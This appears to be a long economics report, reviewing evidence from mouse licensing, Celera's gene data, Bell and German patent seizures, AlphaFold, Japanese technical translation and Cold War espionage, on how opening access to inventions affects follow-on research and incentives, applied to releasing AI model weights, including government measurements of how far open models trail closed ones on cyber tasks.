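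Citations to articles on the newly opened mice rose by 20% to 40% relative to articles on other mice, according to a summary of an early version of Murray and colleagues' study in Williams's *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2010). Most of the extra citations came from researchers and institutions that had not cited work on that mouse before. The citing papers appeared in a wider range of journals and used subject keywords that were new to research on that mouse. The final version of the study, published in 2016, reached the same main conclusions.

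DuPont had restricted the two kinds of mice differently. Academics could already get Onco mice, but they needed a separate license whenever they moved toward an application. After the agreement, citations to Onco mice rose in applied journals. Cre-lox mice had been hard to obtain at all, and their citations rose in basic-research journals. Research on each kind therefore increased where the restriction had held it back, which a general rise in the popularity of engineered mice would not explain.

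Aghion et al. (2010), in *The Public and Private Sectors in the Process of Innovation*, studied only Cre-lox mice and found that yearly publications by academic, government and nonprofit researchers rose by 47%. The whole increase came from papers with new keywords. The agreements were written for academics and, as one would expect, company patents that mention the mice did not respond to them.

The 47% estimate comes from only 28 original articles on Cre-lox mice, compared with 1,895 on knock-out mice. The researchers added up all the citations for each technology in each year, so the estimate compares just two citation trends. Anything else that made Cre-lox mice more attractive after 1998, such as better methods for using them, would inflate the estimate. The agreements also changed the legal terms and the supply of animals at the same time, so the study can't show which mattered more.

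### Celera's head start

Celera, a private company, started sequencing the human genome in 1999, nine years after the publicly funded Human Genome Project began. The public laboratories had to post each sequence online within 24 hours. Celera stopped after publishing a draft genome in 2001, but the public project continued and had sequenced every gene in Celera's draft by 2003. Until then, Celera used contracts to control the genes that only it had sequenced.

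Academics could see the data for free and use them in noncommercial research, but nobody could pass them on. Drug companies paid between $5 million and $15 million a year for access, and universities paid $7,500 to $15,000 for each laboratory. Anyone who wanted to sell a product based on one of the genes had to negotiate a license. Customers paid even though they knew the data would be public within two years.

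Williams compared 1,682 Celera genes with 2,851 genes that the public project sequenced in 2001.

| Outcome by 2009 | Celera genes | Other genes sequenced in 2001 | Shortfall after adjusting for earlier research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers per gene since 2001 | 1.24 | 2.12 | 15% |
| Genes with at least a tentative link to a trait or disease | 40% | 56% | 35% |
| Genes with a well-established link | 4.6% | 7.3% | 21% |
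| Genes that laboratories use in a diagnostic test | 3.0% | 5.4% | 23% |

The adjustment in the last column matters because the two groups of genes differed from the start. The public project had deliberately sequenced some genes of known medical importance, which left Celera with less promising ones, and scientists had published less on Celera's genes before 2001. Williams adjusted for each gene's publications from 1970 to 2000 and expressed the remaining gap as a share of the average for all genes. The gap in papers shrank by more than half, but the gaps in the other outcomes changed less. Williams summarizes the effect as a reduction of 20% to 30%.

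Publication counts may miss some of what makes a gene promising, so Williams also followed the same genes over time. When a gene entered the public domain, it gained about 0.11 more papers a year relative to other genes, or 45% of the yearly average. The number jumped in the first year of free access and stayed higher. If scientists had simply been holding back finished papers until the restrictions ended, the increase would have been brief.

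The most convincing test compares Celera's genes only with one another. The public project sequenced 1,047 of them again in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003. Earlier publications did not predict which genes came first, so the second group had been restricted for an extra year more or less by chance. By 2004 the two groups were attracting similar numbers of new papers. But through 2009 a smaller share of the second group had a known link to a trait or disease, and the group seemed to stay about a year behind. Some of the yearly differences are only weakly significant, and Williams could not rule out a gap somewhat longer or shorter than a year, but researchers do not appear to have made up the lost time once the data were free.

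Williams warns that these estimates, like other relative estimates, overstate the loss to science if geneticists who avoided Celera's data worked on public genes instead. The loss would then come from scientists taking their second choice of project, and it could still be large if the restricted genes were the more valuable ones.

### Why gene patents did less

Patents on human genes caused more public alarm than Celera's contracts, but they seem to have done less damage to research. In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (2019), Bhaven Sampat and Heidi Williams matched the gene sequences in US patent applications with later research and product development. Applicants had tended to patent genes that were already more valuable, so simply comparing patented and unpatented genes would be misleading. Sampat and Williams instead compared genes in successful applications with genes in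 applications that the Patent Office had rejected. They also used differences in leniency among patent examiners. Applicants do not choose their examiner, so a gene can be patented for reasons unrelated to its promise. Both methods showed that gene patents had, on average, no important effect on follow-on research.

This average can hide individual patents that did a lot of harm. The comparison also measures only the added effect of granting a patent. If companies avoided a gene once someone applied to patent it, and kept avoiding it after a rejection, the harm would affect both groups and the comparison would not show it.

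A likely reason for the difference is that Celera controlled the data, while a patent holder controlled only the right to use an invention. A gene patent application discloses the sequence, so scientists could read it and work with it at a small risk of a lawsuit. Celera's customers had to sign an agreement before they saw any data. Access to mice differed in a similar way. According to Aghion et al., both knock-out and Cre-lox mice were patented, but nobody enforced the knock-out patent against academics, while DuPont used the Cre-lox patent to limit what they could do. Knock-out research flourished, with more than 10,000 follow-on articles a year. Williams also cites surveys suggesting that biomedical researchers change projects when they can't get data, software or materials.

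Celera let academics use its data for free, but Williams suggests that unclear terms still discouraged them. One scientist did not know whether the ban on redistribution covered graduate students, and many academics hoped to commercialize their work later, which would have required a license. To negotiate a license, companies had to tell Celera what they planned to make, even though Celera was developing gene-based products too. Companies also usually negotiated after spending money on the research, when they were in a weak position to refuse Celera's price.

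Published weights with a restrictive license are the closest AI counterpart to a gene patent, because users already have the model when they decide whether to obey the license. A hosted model is closer to Celera's database, because users must first accept a contract and then send their ideas through the servers of a company that may be working on a competing product. The genetic evidence suggests that a restrictive license would slow follow-on research less than keeping the weights on the developer's servers.

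### Newcomers and new directions

In the mouse and resource-center studies, much of the gain came from outside the established users. The keyword measure is slightly biased toward this result, because researchers had used the restricted mice less and so had left more keywords unused. That bias wouldn't explain why so many of the citing authors and institutions were new, or why the gains at the ATCC were largest for papers from lesser-known journals.

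Murray and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of research in stages. A researcher at a company has to pursue the project that leads toward a product, and succeeds with probability p. An academic is free to follow something more interesting, and does the practical project only with probability α. Researchers dislike giving up that choice, so a company has to pay each one an extra (1 − α)z on top of the academic wage w, where z is the cost to the researcher of doing the less appealing project. If the next stage is worth V, then

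company's expected gain = pV − w − (1 − α)z
university's expected gain = αpV − w

The company does better than the university only when pV is greater than z. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the finished product is worth 100, p and α are both one half, z is 30 and w is 2. At the last stage, the company gains 33 and the university 23. At the stage before, success is worth only that 33, so the company would lose 0.5 while the university would gain 6.25. On this reasoning, early research belongs in universities, where researchers pursue unplanned directions.

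Restrictions are most likely to stop research in those unplanned directions. A company with a clear product in mind can negotiate for a mouse, but a biologist with a vague idea will probably try something else. The owner of a tool also can't license uses that nobody has thought of yet. Restricting model weights may have a similar effect, though most of the scientists in these studies already had laboratories and training. Opening access to the mice brought in new biologists, but the study does not suggest that it brought in people without those resources.

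### AlphaFold

The most direct evidence about AI comes from AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind model that predicts the shapes of proteins. Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into complicated shapes, which help to reveal what the proteins do. Finding a protein's shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. In a blind test in 2020, AlphaFold2 averaged nearly 90 points out of 100, about the level the organizers treated as equal to an experiment. DeepMind released the code and 365,000 predicted structures in July 2021, and a year later it released predictions for every known protein, more than 200 million.

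*How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) is the most detailed evaluation so far. Hill and Stein reasoned that a prediction adds little when an experiment has already revealed a protein's structure, so they compared research on these solved proteins with research on unsolved ones. They used a curated database of about 547,000 proteins, 8% of which were solved. Research on the two groups grew at similar rates until 2021. Afterwards, research on unsolved proteins rose by 16% to 25% relative to research on solved ones, and by 2024 the gap had reached 35% to 40%. These figures exclude papers that reported an experimental structure, so they reflect how other biologists used the information.

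Before AlphaFold, the average solved protein had attracted 9 to 18 times as many papers as the average unsolved one, so Hill and Stein sensibly compare growth rates rather than raw counts. But the unsolved proteins, though far more numerous, accounted for only around half of the papers. A 16% to 25% increase in papers on unsolved proteins would add about a tenth to the total, even if none of the extra work came at the expense of solved proteins.

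It is also unclear how much of the increase AlphaFold caused. Papers on unsolved proteins cited the main AlphaFold articles about 50% more often than papers on solved proteins did, which supports Hill and Stein's explanation. But only about 2% of all protein papers cited any of those articles in 2024, so most of the extra research must have used AlphaFold without citing it, followed from other people's use of it, or had another cause. Hill and Stein suspect that many authors leave out the citation. Their estimate of the increase falls to between 7% and 17% when they count a protein as solved if an experiment had revealed the structure of a broadly similar one.

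After AlphaFold became available, scientists deposited new experimental protein structures at about the same rate as before, and top journals kept publishing them, but the method changed. Researchers find it much easier to work out a structure from X-ray data when they can start from a similar known structure. Before AlphaFold, the share of structures solved with this shortcut was 40 percentage points lower for proteins without a known relative than for other proteins. By early 2024 the gap was below 10 points, and more than half of the reported starting structures for proteins without a known relative were AlphaFold predictions.

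Early drug research has not increased in the same way. Hill and Stein counted tests of whether small molecules bind to each protein and found no significant shift toward unsolved proteins, though the estimate is imprecise and companies keep many of their tests private. The NIH estimates that drugs could target as many as 4,500 proteins, and approved drugs target only about 15% of those, which suggests that experimenters had not already solved all the proteins that matter for medicine. Hill and Stein think the more likely explanation is that drug developers first need to know what a protein does and whether it contributes to a disease, which takes experiments in cells and animals. Papers on how the unsolved proteins relate to disease have increased since 2023, so drug research may follow.

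Other evaluations are mixed on who benefited. Yu's *The Impacts of AI at Scale* (2026) compared structural biologists with scientists in other fields. The structural biologists published no more papers than before, but their new projects received 10% more citations. According to Hill and Stein, Yu also found that the most productive structural biologists were the most likely to adopt AlphaFold, which widened their citation lead. Among experts in the field, then, a free tool helped the leaders most, unlike the mice. That adoption pattern also complicates *AI in Science* (2025), in which Ampudia Vicente and Richardson of the Innovation Growth Lab measured how AlphaFold use was associated with outcomes across 5 million publications, patents and structures. DeepMind supported their work, but they controlled their own methods. If stronger scientists adopt a tool sooner, their papers will look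 better even if the tool did not help.

Studies also disagree about whether AI predictions broadened research. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (2026) reports that the predictions drew structural biologists toward new areas. Hill and Stein cite the economist Qian, who found that experimenters moved away from proteins that AlphaFold predicts very well, but Hill and Stein saw almost no such shift in the field as a whole. Mohnen and Gans warn that scientists can produce more experimental data without broadening its range.

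### From AlphaFold to general-purpose models

AlphaFold is a favorable case for measuring the effect of AI on science because it does one clearly defined task and arrived suddenly, when no other tool came close. Hill and Stein could also use proteins whose structures were already solved as a comparison group, since AlphaFold made little difference for them. A general-purpose language model affects many tasks in every field, so it leaves no obvious comparison group.

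In 2021 DeepMind released AlphaFold's code and also put its predicted protein structures in a free database, so biologists could look up a protein without running the model. Hill and Stein's estimates combine the effects of the database and the code. Someone who downloads a language model, by contrast, has to find hardware to run it, work out what to ask and check the answers. So the speed of AlphaFold's adoption by biologists is a poor guide to how quickly scientists will use newly released language model weights.

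The bottleneck in drug research may not apply to general-purpose models, however. AlphaFold supplied only structures, so progress still depended on the other steps. A general-purpose model can read the literature, plan experiments and write the analysis code, which could speed up some of those steps. Researchers would still have to run the tests on cells and animals, and the AlphaFold studies can't show how much of the delay would remain.

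These cases are more informative about how the value of new access depends on the substitutes researchers already have. AlphaFold changed research mainly on proteins that had no known structure, and a scientist who can already rent a strong closed model is more like a biologist whose protein already had one. Releasing weights should add most for work that a hosted model does not allow, such as examining a model's internal activity, retraining it, or using it on records that may not leave a hospital. Safety researchers do much of the first two kinds of work.

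## Whether forced sharing weakened the incentive to invent

Celera paid to sequence genes because it expected to sell the data. Its contracts slowed other people's research, but without them it would have had less reason to do the sequencing. Any policy that opens an invention to everyone faces this trade-off. Sharing an existing invention lets more people use and build on it, but inventors who expect to be forced to share the next one may decide it isn't worth the cost.

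Governments have forced firms to share inventions through compulsory licensing, which lets other firms use a patent without its owner's consent, usually for a modest royalty. Patent owners say this discourages research. When Brazil licensed an HIV drug this way in 2007, the American company Merck called it an "expropriation of intellectual property" (Moser and Voena 2012, *Compulsory Licensing*).

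A simple expression shows what is at stake for an inventor who is considering a new product:

expected gain = (1 − p)R + pr − e − I

Here p is the chance that the inventor will have to share the product, R is the profit if it keeps control, r is the profit if it shares, I is the cost of the research, and e is the profit from the inventor's older products that the new one would replace. Suppose, with invented numbers, that R is 100, r is 20, e is 30 and I is 60. If the inventor expects to keep control, p is 0 and the gain is 10.

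If the government opens the inventor's old patents and everyone believes it will never do so again, the old products earn less, so e falls to 5 and the gain from inventing rises to 35. But if the inventor expects the government to open half of the inventor's future products too, p is 0.5 and the inventor expects to lose 5 by inventing. Forced sharing can therefore strengthen or weaken the incentive to invent, depending on whether inventors expect it to happen again.

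### Bell's patents

In 1949 the US government sued to break up the Bell System, which ran most of the country's telephone network, made its equipment and owned Bell Labs, where the transistor was invented. The Defense Department, which relied on Bell Labs, lobbied against a breakup. The case ended in January 1956 with a consent decree, a court-approved settlement that required Bell to license its 7,820 existing patents without royalties and barred it from entering any business except telecommunications.

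*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) compares 4,533 of the Bell patents with about 70,000 patents from other owners, matched by year, technology class and number of citations before 1949. Other companies cited the two groups at similar rates until 1954. From 1955 to 1960 they cited the Bell patents 17% more than expected from the matched patents. The rise began a year before the decree, probably because Bell had proposed licensing in 1954 and newspapers were reporting on the negotiations by May 1955. General Electric and three other companies that already had access to Bell's patents did not cite them more, so a general boom in Bell's fields is an unlikely explanation.

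Young, small companies and individual inventors increased their citations by 32%, and everyone else by 6%. But citations did not increase in telecommunications equipment, the market the lawsuit was about. Bell's local telephone companies bought their equipment from Bell's own factory and refused to connect anyone else's telephones, so a competitor could use the patents but had almost nobody to sell to. The version Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues published in 2020 also finds a lasting increase in innovation only outside telecommunications.

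Bell built on its old patents a little less: its citations to them fell by 0.006 per patent per year, while other companies' citations rose by 0.020. But Bell did not cut back its research. Bell Labs grew from 10,000 employees in 1955 to 15,000 in 1965, and Bell's patenting stayed only slightly below what the growth of other companies in the same fields would predict. Bell did shift its research toward telecommunications, the only business it was still allowed to be in.

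Bell's case is weak evidence that forced sharing is harmless to inventors. Bell could still charge royalties on any patent issued after the decree, at about the same rates as before. Regulators also set the profit it could earn as a telephone monopoly, so it had little reason to cut research. And the decree was good news for Bell, because the alternative was a breakup. Its shares gained about 11% relative to other large companies in early 1954, when the settlement talks began.

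A company that expects forced sharing may delay its patents to avoid it. The free licenses covered only patents issued before the decree. Starting in early 1955, the patents that Bell had applied for in 1953 took longer to issue than other companies' patents from the same year. Watzinger and colleagues conclude that Bell was delaying them until it could charge royalties.

### German patents in American hands

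The seizure of German copyrights in 1942 had a precedent. A week before the armistice of November 1918, Congress amended the Trading with the Enemy Act to confiscate all enemy-owned patents. From 1919 the Chemical Foundation licensed them nonexclusively to American firms.

Moser and Voena divided organic chemistry into 7,248 narrow technologies. American firms had licensed at least one enemy patent in 336 of them. After the war, American inventors received 0.151 more patents a year in each of those 336 than in each of the others, an increase of 20% to 25%. French inventors, who could not get licenses, did not patent more in the same technologies. American firms chose which patents to license, so they may have picked fields where demand was growing anyway. But the results were similar when Moser and Voena used every patent available for licensing, not just those the firms chose.

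The largest gains came six to nine years after most of the licenses, because American chemists had to learn how to use the patents. In a 1923 court case, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia could not make a gout drug from the German patent. The German company BASF had omitted critical details of its ammonia process from its patent application, and American firms took nearly a decade to reproduce it. DuPont gained about four times as much from its own licenses as from other firms' licenses.

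### The inventors who lost their patents

Those results cover the firms that received the licenses. Baten, Bianchi and Moser (2015), in *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?*, studied the Germans who had lost control of their patents. They collected all 79,591 chemical patents that Germany granted on applications filed from 1900 to 1930 and sorted them into 212 fields, 101 of which included a patent that an American firm had licensed.

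German inventors applied for 2.97 more patents a year in the licensed fields after 1918 than the comparison predicts, an increase of 28%. Some of these may have been defensive patents of little value. German patent holders had to pay a rising annual fee to keep a patent in force, so Baten and colleagues separately counted patents kept for at least five years. These rose by 17%.

The 28% figure is less certain than it looks, because patenting in the licensed fields was already growing faster than in the others, by about 0.2 patents a year. When Baten and colleagues adjusted for this, their estimate rose to 5.02 patents. But their adjustment stops the trend in 1918, so in effect it compares the 1920s with the trend's starting point around 1900. If the trend had continued, it would have added about 3.2 patents between the middle of the earlier period and the middle of the later one, which is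 more than the whole effect estimated before the adjustment. On the other hand, annual patenting in the licensed fields rose by about 3.6 patents between 1918–21 and 1924, when the old trend would have added only about one. Some increase is therefore likely, though its size is uncertain. There is no sign of the overall fall that opponents of compulsory licensing would predict.

Azo dyes, the field with the most licensed patents (436), are an exception. German patenting in the field fell from 29 a year to 24. Baten and colleagues attribute the fall to dye makers' excess capacity after the war. A weaker incentive to invent could also explain it, but fields with ten or more licensed patents had the largest increase in patenting overall.

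Competition may explain why the German inventors kept inventing. In the licensed fields, the average number of active German firms that had lost no patents rose from 2.3 to 3.9 after 1918, and newcomers to a field produced 39% of its later patents. The 50 firms that had lost patents also patented more in these fields. Their estimated increase is 91%, but it falls to 35% if the data end in 1924, after which the largest firms merged into IG Farben and Baten and colleagues had to guess how to divide its patents among them.

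Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopolist gains less from inventing than a competitive firm does, because the new product replaces its existing profits. The US seizure of German patents during the First World War reduced German firms' existing profits but had little effect on the profits they could expect from new inventions. The firms kept their German patents and resumed patenting in the United States in the 1920s. They also kept their tacit knowledge, which their American competitors needed years to acquire. A developer that publishes weights hands over something that already works, so tacit knowledge gives it less protection.

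### Countries without patent laws

*How Do Patent Laws Influence Innovation?* (Moser 2003) compares the inventions that different countries displayed at nineteenth-century world fairs. Inventors from countries without patent laws concentrated on industries where they could protect their work through secrecy, such as food processing and scientific instruments. Moser concludes that introducing strong patent laws may change the direction of invention more than the amount. The countries differed in many other ways, so this is weaker causal evidence than the wartime seizures, but it covers a lasting absence of patent protection rather than a single event.

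### Why AI developers publish weights

Unlike Bell and the German firms, AI developers who publish weights do so voluntarily, so they must expect to gain something from it. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) estimates that gain using an economic model in which developers choose how open to make each AI model, and application developers choose among the AI models according to quality, openness and cost. Openness reduces a developer's sales and helps its rivals, but application developers who adapt an open model also generate knowledge that its owner can use to improve the next one. Jamison and Yu estimate that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate cost, and conclude that the prospect of better models and more users later makes up the difference.

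They inferred that later benefit rather than measuring it directly. They set the cost of openness so that the model reproduced developers' actual choices, then calculated how much future value would make those choices rational. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that openness costs 100 and earns 45 at once. The method assigns the other 55 to future gains, because a rational developer would not otherwise have published. But a developer might also publish because it has too few chips to serve its customers, or because its government wants it to. The method would count those motives as future gains too.

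A developer that keeps its weights closed still has to compete with free models. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, measured how fast models lose value on OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can easily switch models. A frontier model's share of revenue halves about twelve weeks after its launch period and falls by 96% in a year. Newer models from other companies take four-fifths of the lost share, and price cuts explain almost none of the loss. The study counts open and closed competitors together, so it does not measure how much open weights speed up the loss for closed models. The fall in share overstates the fall in income because the market is growing quickly. Frontier models still on sale a year later typically earned about as much as before.

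The know-how that a developer carries into its next model lasts longer than the model itself, losing roughly 40% to 50% of its value a year by one estimate. A developer that publishes weights gives away the model but keeps much of this longer-lived asset, including its data, methods and staff. It therefore loses less by publishing than it first appears, as long as rivals can't learn too much from the weights.

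Distillation is closer to a forced license, because the owner doesn't consent and rivals can repeat it with every new model. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges with its models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) notes that the claims remain contested. Like the inventors in countries without patent laws, developers of closed models have responded by relying more on secrecy. They hide or summarize their models' reasoning steps, which would be the most useful training material for a competitor.

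### How investors reacted to open models

Share prices should reflect what investors expect AI companies to earn. Taboga compared prices around the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, in January 2025 and the unveiling of Kimi K3 in July 2026.

| Price change | DeepSeek R1, January 24–27, 2025 | Kimi K3, July 15–17, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq 100 index | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
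| US semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | no data | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | no data | −35.1% |

DeepSeek charged $2.19 for a million tokens (words or parts of words) of R1's output, compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview, and reported very low training costs. Investors apparently concluded that AI would need fewer chips, so chip companies lost the most. Kimi K3 cost $15 per million tokens, much closer to the price of the leading closed models, and the largest losses fell on Zhipu and MiniMax, Chinese companies that also publish weights and depend on selling models. Alibaba publishes strong open models too, but it has many other businesses, and its shares barely moved. The pattern suggests that an open release hurts other developers of open models more than it hurts companies with products and customers of their own.

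These figures can't separate the effect of openness from the effect of a strong new competitor. Moonshot had not yet published K3's weights when the prices moved, and a closed model of the same quality might have caused similar losses. Both periods also fell during earnings seasons, and in July 2026 investors were reacting to a wider fall in chip stocks and to renewed escalation in the war between the United States and Iran. Taboga does not claim that the releases caused the price changes.

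Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, compared 23 open and 24 closed releases, which helps separate the effect of openness from that of AI progress in general. Yields on long-term US government bonds rose by about 0.1 percentage points around the open releases and fell by about the same amount around the closed ones. One possible reason is that companies borrow more to build their own systems around open models, which would mean openness increases investment. But yields also respond to beliefs about economic growth and catastrophe, and many of the 31-day periods Björkegren studied overlapped. The results for technology shares were too noisy to support a conclusion.

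### One seizure or a series of releases

The historical cases give good reason to expect that open weights will redirect investment, but less reason to expect that they won't reduce it. Bell moved its research toward the business it still controlled, and cheap access to models should likewise push AI companies toward products, computing capacity and customer relationships, which competitors can't download. The Bell case also suggests that newcomers will gain most in markets where the large AI companies don't control access to customers.

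The claim that investment will not fall is much less secure. Baten and colleagues warn that firms saw the 1919 seizure as a one-time response to war, and that inventors might invest less if they expected another. They compare this with a problem that the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described in 1977. Once an invention exists, a government always has a reason to open it, so a promise to protect the next one is hard to believe.

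Open-weight releases recur. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro less than four months after it unveiled K3, and investors can expect more such releases. In the expression above, each release reduces the profits from a closed developer's existing models, which strengthens its incentive to replace them. But the expectation of further releases also reduces R, the profit it can hope for from every future model. The German evidence shows only the first effect. The German gains came mainly from fields that a few firms had dominated and were close to zero in fields that were already competitive. These estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that the first effect may be weaker in AI, where new competitors appear at the frontier almost continuously.

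AI investment has not fallen so far. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in early 2025 to $82 billion a year later. Zhang and colleagues report that the four largest American cloud companies planned to spend about $325 billion on data centers and other capital in 2025, and that forecasts for 2026 exceeded $500 billion. But demand for AI was growing rapidly, and nobody can observe how much these companies would have spent without open models. Most of the money also goes to hardware, which can run both open and closed models. Developers do not disclose enough about their spending on new models to test whether open models have reduced it.

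How much developers lose should depend heavily on how soon the weights become public. If a rival matches a developer's model with free weights at launch, the developer loses the weeks when its market share would be highest. If the weights appear a year later, newer models will already have taken most of that share. Requiring developers to publish only their older models would therefore weaken the incentive to build new ones much less than requiring them to publish every model at launch, but it would also give outsiders less capable models.

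## How far and how fast released capability spreads

Publishing weights makes a model available to everyone on the same day, but people adopt it at very different speeds. Economists have measured the effects of gaining access to foreign technical knowledge in two countries, Japan in the nineteenth century and East Germany in the twentieth. Both countries benefited, but how much an industry gained depended on what it already had or had paid for besides the knowledge.

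### Japan's technical books

In 1854 the Americans, who had just forced Japan to open to foreigners, showed the Japanese a working locomotive and a telegraph. Seeing the machines changed little, and over the next decade writers kept adding about 100 new words a year to Japanese, which still had no terms for most of the new technology. A government institute then produced a small English-Japanese dictionary in 1862 and a much larger one in 1871. Translators built technical terms from familiar Chinese characters, such as *denshin* ("electric message") for the telegraph. Writers added about 500 new words a year in the 1860s and more than 1,000 a year after the larger dictionary. Only eight Western technical books had appeared in Japanese between 1500 and 1860, but by 1900 there were 608.

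Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025), in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, used Japan's burst of translation to test whether codification spreads technology. Codification means putting know-how into a form that people can learn from without meeting the person who has it. They searched library catalogs in 33 languages and found that English, French, German and Italian accounted for 84% of all technical books in 1870. There were 71 in Arabic. By 1890 Japanese had more technical books than any language except English and French. The state paid for much of this translation, and at least 74% of the people who translated technical books into Japanese between 1870 and 1885 worked for the government. Private publishers had little reason to translate these books, since competitors could paraphrase a translation and sell their own version.

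Manufactured goods made up about a quarter of Japan's exports until 1883, then rose quickly and stayed at around 60% from the late 1890s. The timing fits, but Japan was changing in many ways at once, so Juhász and colleagues also compared industries. They reasoned that translated books should help an industry more if British inventions were more relevant to it. To measure relevance, they compared the words in each industry's technical manuals with the words in British patents from 1780 to 1852, using cosine similarity:

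similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are lists of how often each word appears in the two texts. In an invented example, the patents use "spindle" four times, "steam" three times and "kiln" never. A cotton manual that uses those words three, four and zero times scores 24/25, or 0.96, and a charcoal manual that uses them zero, three and four times scores 9/25, or 0.36.

Between 1880 and 1910, Japanese industries with a relevance score one standard deviation higher increased their exports 12 percentage points a year faster and their productivity 1.2 points a year faster. The pattern appeared in Japan only from the 1890s, after the technical books existed. On average, regions whose languages had few technical books did not show it, and regions that used one of the four main technical languages showed it more weakly.

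The relevance measure does not depend on what translators chose to translate, so a textile boom that attracted textile translations would not distort it. But Japan is one country, and anything else that reached it in the late 1880s and helped cotton mills more than charcoal burners would produce the same result. The government's best-known reforms are a poor explanation because most were complete by 1875, a decade or more before the change.

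Japan also built elementary schools and universities, and large cotton mills opened training schools that taught from translated catalogs of the British machine maker Platt Brothers. The estimate therefore describes the effect of books in a country that was training people to use them. Juhász and colleagues suggest that access to technical knowledge may have been necessary for industrialization but not sufficient.

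### East Germany's informants

Between 1970 and 1989, East German informants in the West sent home confidential technical information from Western companies. Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, compared this flow, industry by industry, with the gap between East and West German total factor productivity, the output an industry gets from a given amount of labor and capital. According to ITIF (2022), a Washington think tank, the paper found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the flow narrowed the gap by 7.3 percentage points.

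Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without the espionage, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. For example, a ratio of 60% would have been 52%. BSE Focus' *The benefits of industrial espionage* reports that the productivity gap would have been 9.5% wider, which is not directly comparable because it describes the gap rather than the ratio.

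Spying does not target industries at random, and if East German officials directed informants toward industries where they were already investing heavily, some of the productivity gain came from the investment. The spying also continued for two decades, so it was not a single sudden shock.

Most of East Germany's gain from stolen West German information came from relatively few high-quality pieces. Iaria and colleagues found something similar for the top 1% of research after 1914. East Germany's gain was particularly large in industries already close to the West German frontier, which had most of the skills and equipment needed to use stolen documents. Nineteenth-century Japan started much further behind and still gained, but its government had spent decades on dictionaries, translations and schools.

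### Availability and complements

American companies that licensed German chemical patents after the First World War needed years to learn how to use them. This is the clearest case in which documents alone were not enough. Some German patents left out critical details, but even a willing author cannot write down everything. Juhász and colleagues give the example of a master spinner, who could not describe every hand movement and may not even be aware of some of them.

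The cases suggest that people can start using released knowledge only once they have both access to it and the complements it requires, such as equipment. Cheaper German books, for example, did little for chemists who still needed expensive laboratories.

Weights contain more know-how than a patent does, because the model carries out the task. A reader of the Platt Brothers catalog still had to learn to spin. A person who runs a coding model doesn't have to learn to program, although they do need to be able to tell whether the program works. Hardware, money and engineering skill are still scarce, and they determine who can use the weights. How long those people would have waited without the release depends on the progress of other open models.

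### How far open models trail closed ones

The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. Testers usually estimate it by finding the closed models that scored about the same as a new open-weight model and counting the months between the release dates.

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking skills. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The testers gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from beginner problems to problems for specialists with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and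 OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older.

AISI also ran each model ten times on a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few simulated networks. It is also unclear from this test whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or loses track of a long plan.

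The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 on cybersecurity, software, science and mathematics. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched the model to GPT-5.2 overall and to Opus 4.6 on cybersecurity. CAISI combined the results using item response theory, which estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, so models can be compared even if they did not attempt all the same tasks. On CAISI's scale, a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise a 50% chance of success to about 91%.

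A programmer who writes as yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used the public index from Artificial Analysis instead and found a shorter lag. The estimates for this one model differ by a factor of two:

| Tester | Test | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | Index of public benchmarks | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 |
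| CAISI | Cybersecurity benchmarks | Opus 4.6 | about 4 |
| CAISI | All fields combined | GPT-5.2 | about 6 |
| AISI | Simulated network attack | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 |

Estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open model, vary similarly. AISI found it five months behind on the short tasks, while CAISI found it about eight months behind overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

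### Why the estimates differ

Part of the difference comes from the benchmarks. Developers can tune a model for a public test, so an open model may do worse on a test its developer has never seen. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of software repairs, GLM-5.2 scored 75% against 81% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private CAISI test that asks models to rewrite programs in another language, it scored 42% against 78%. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

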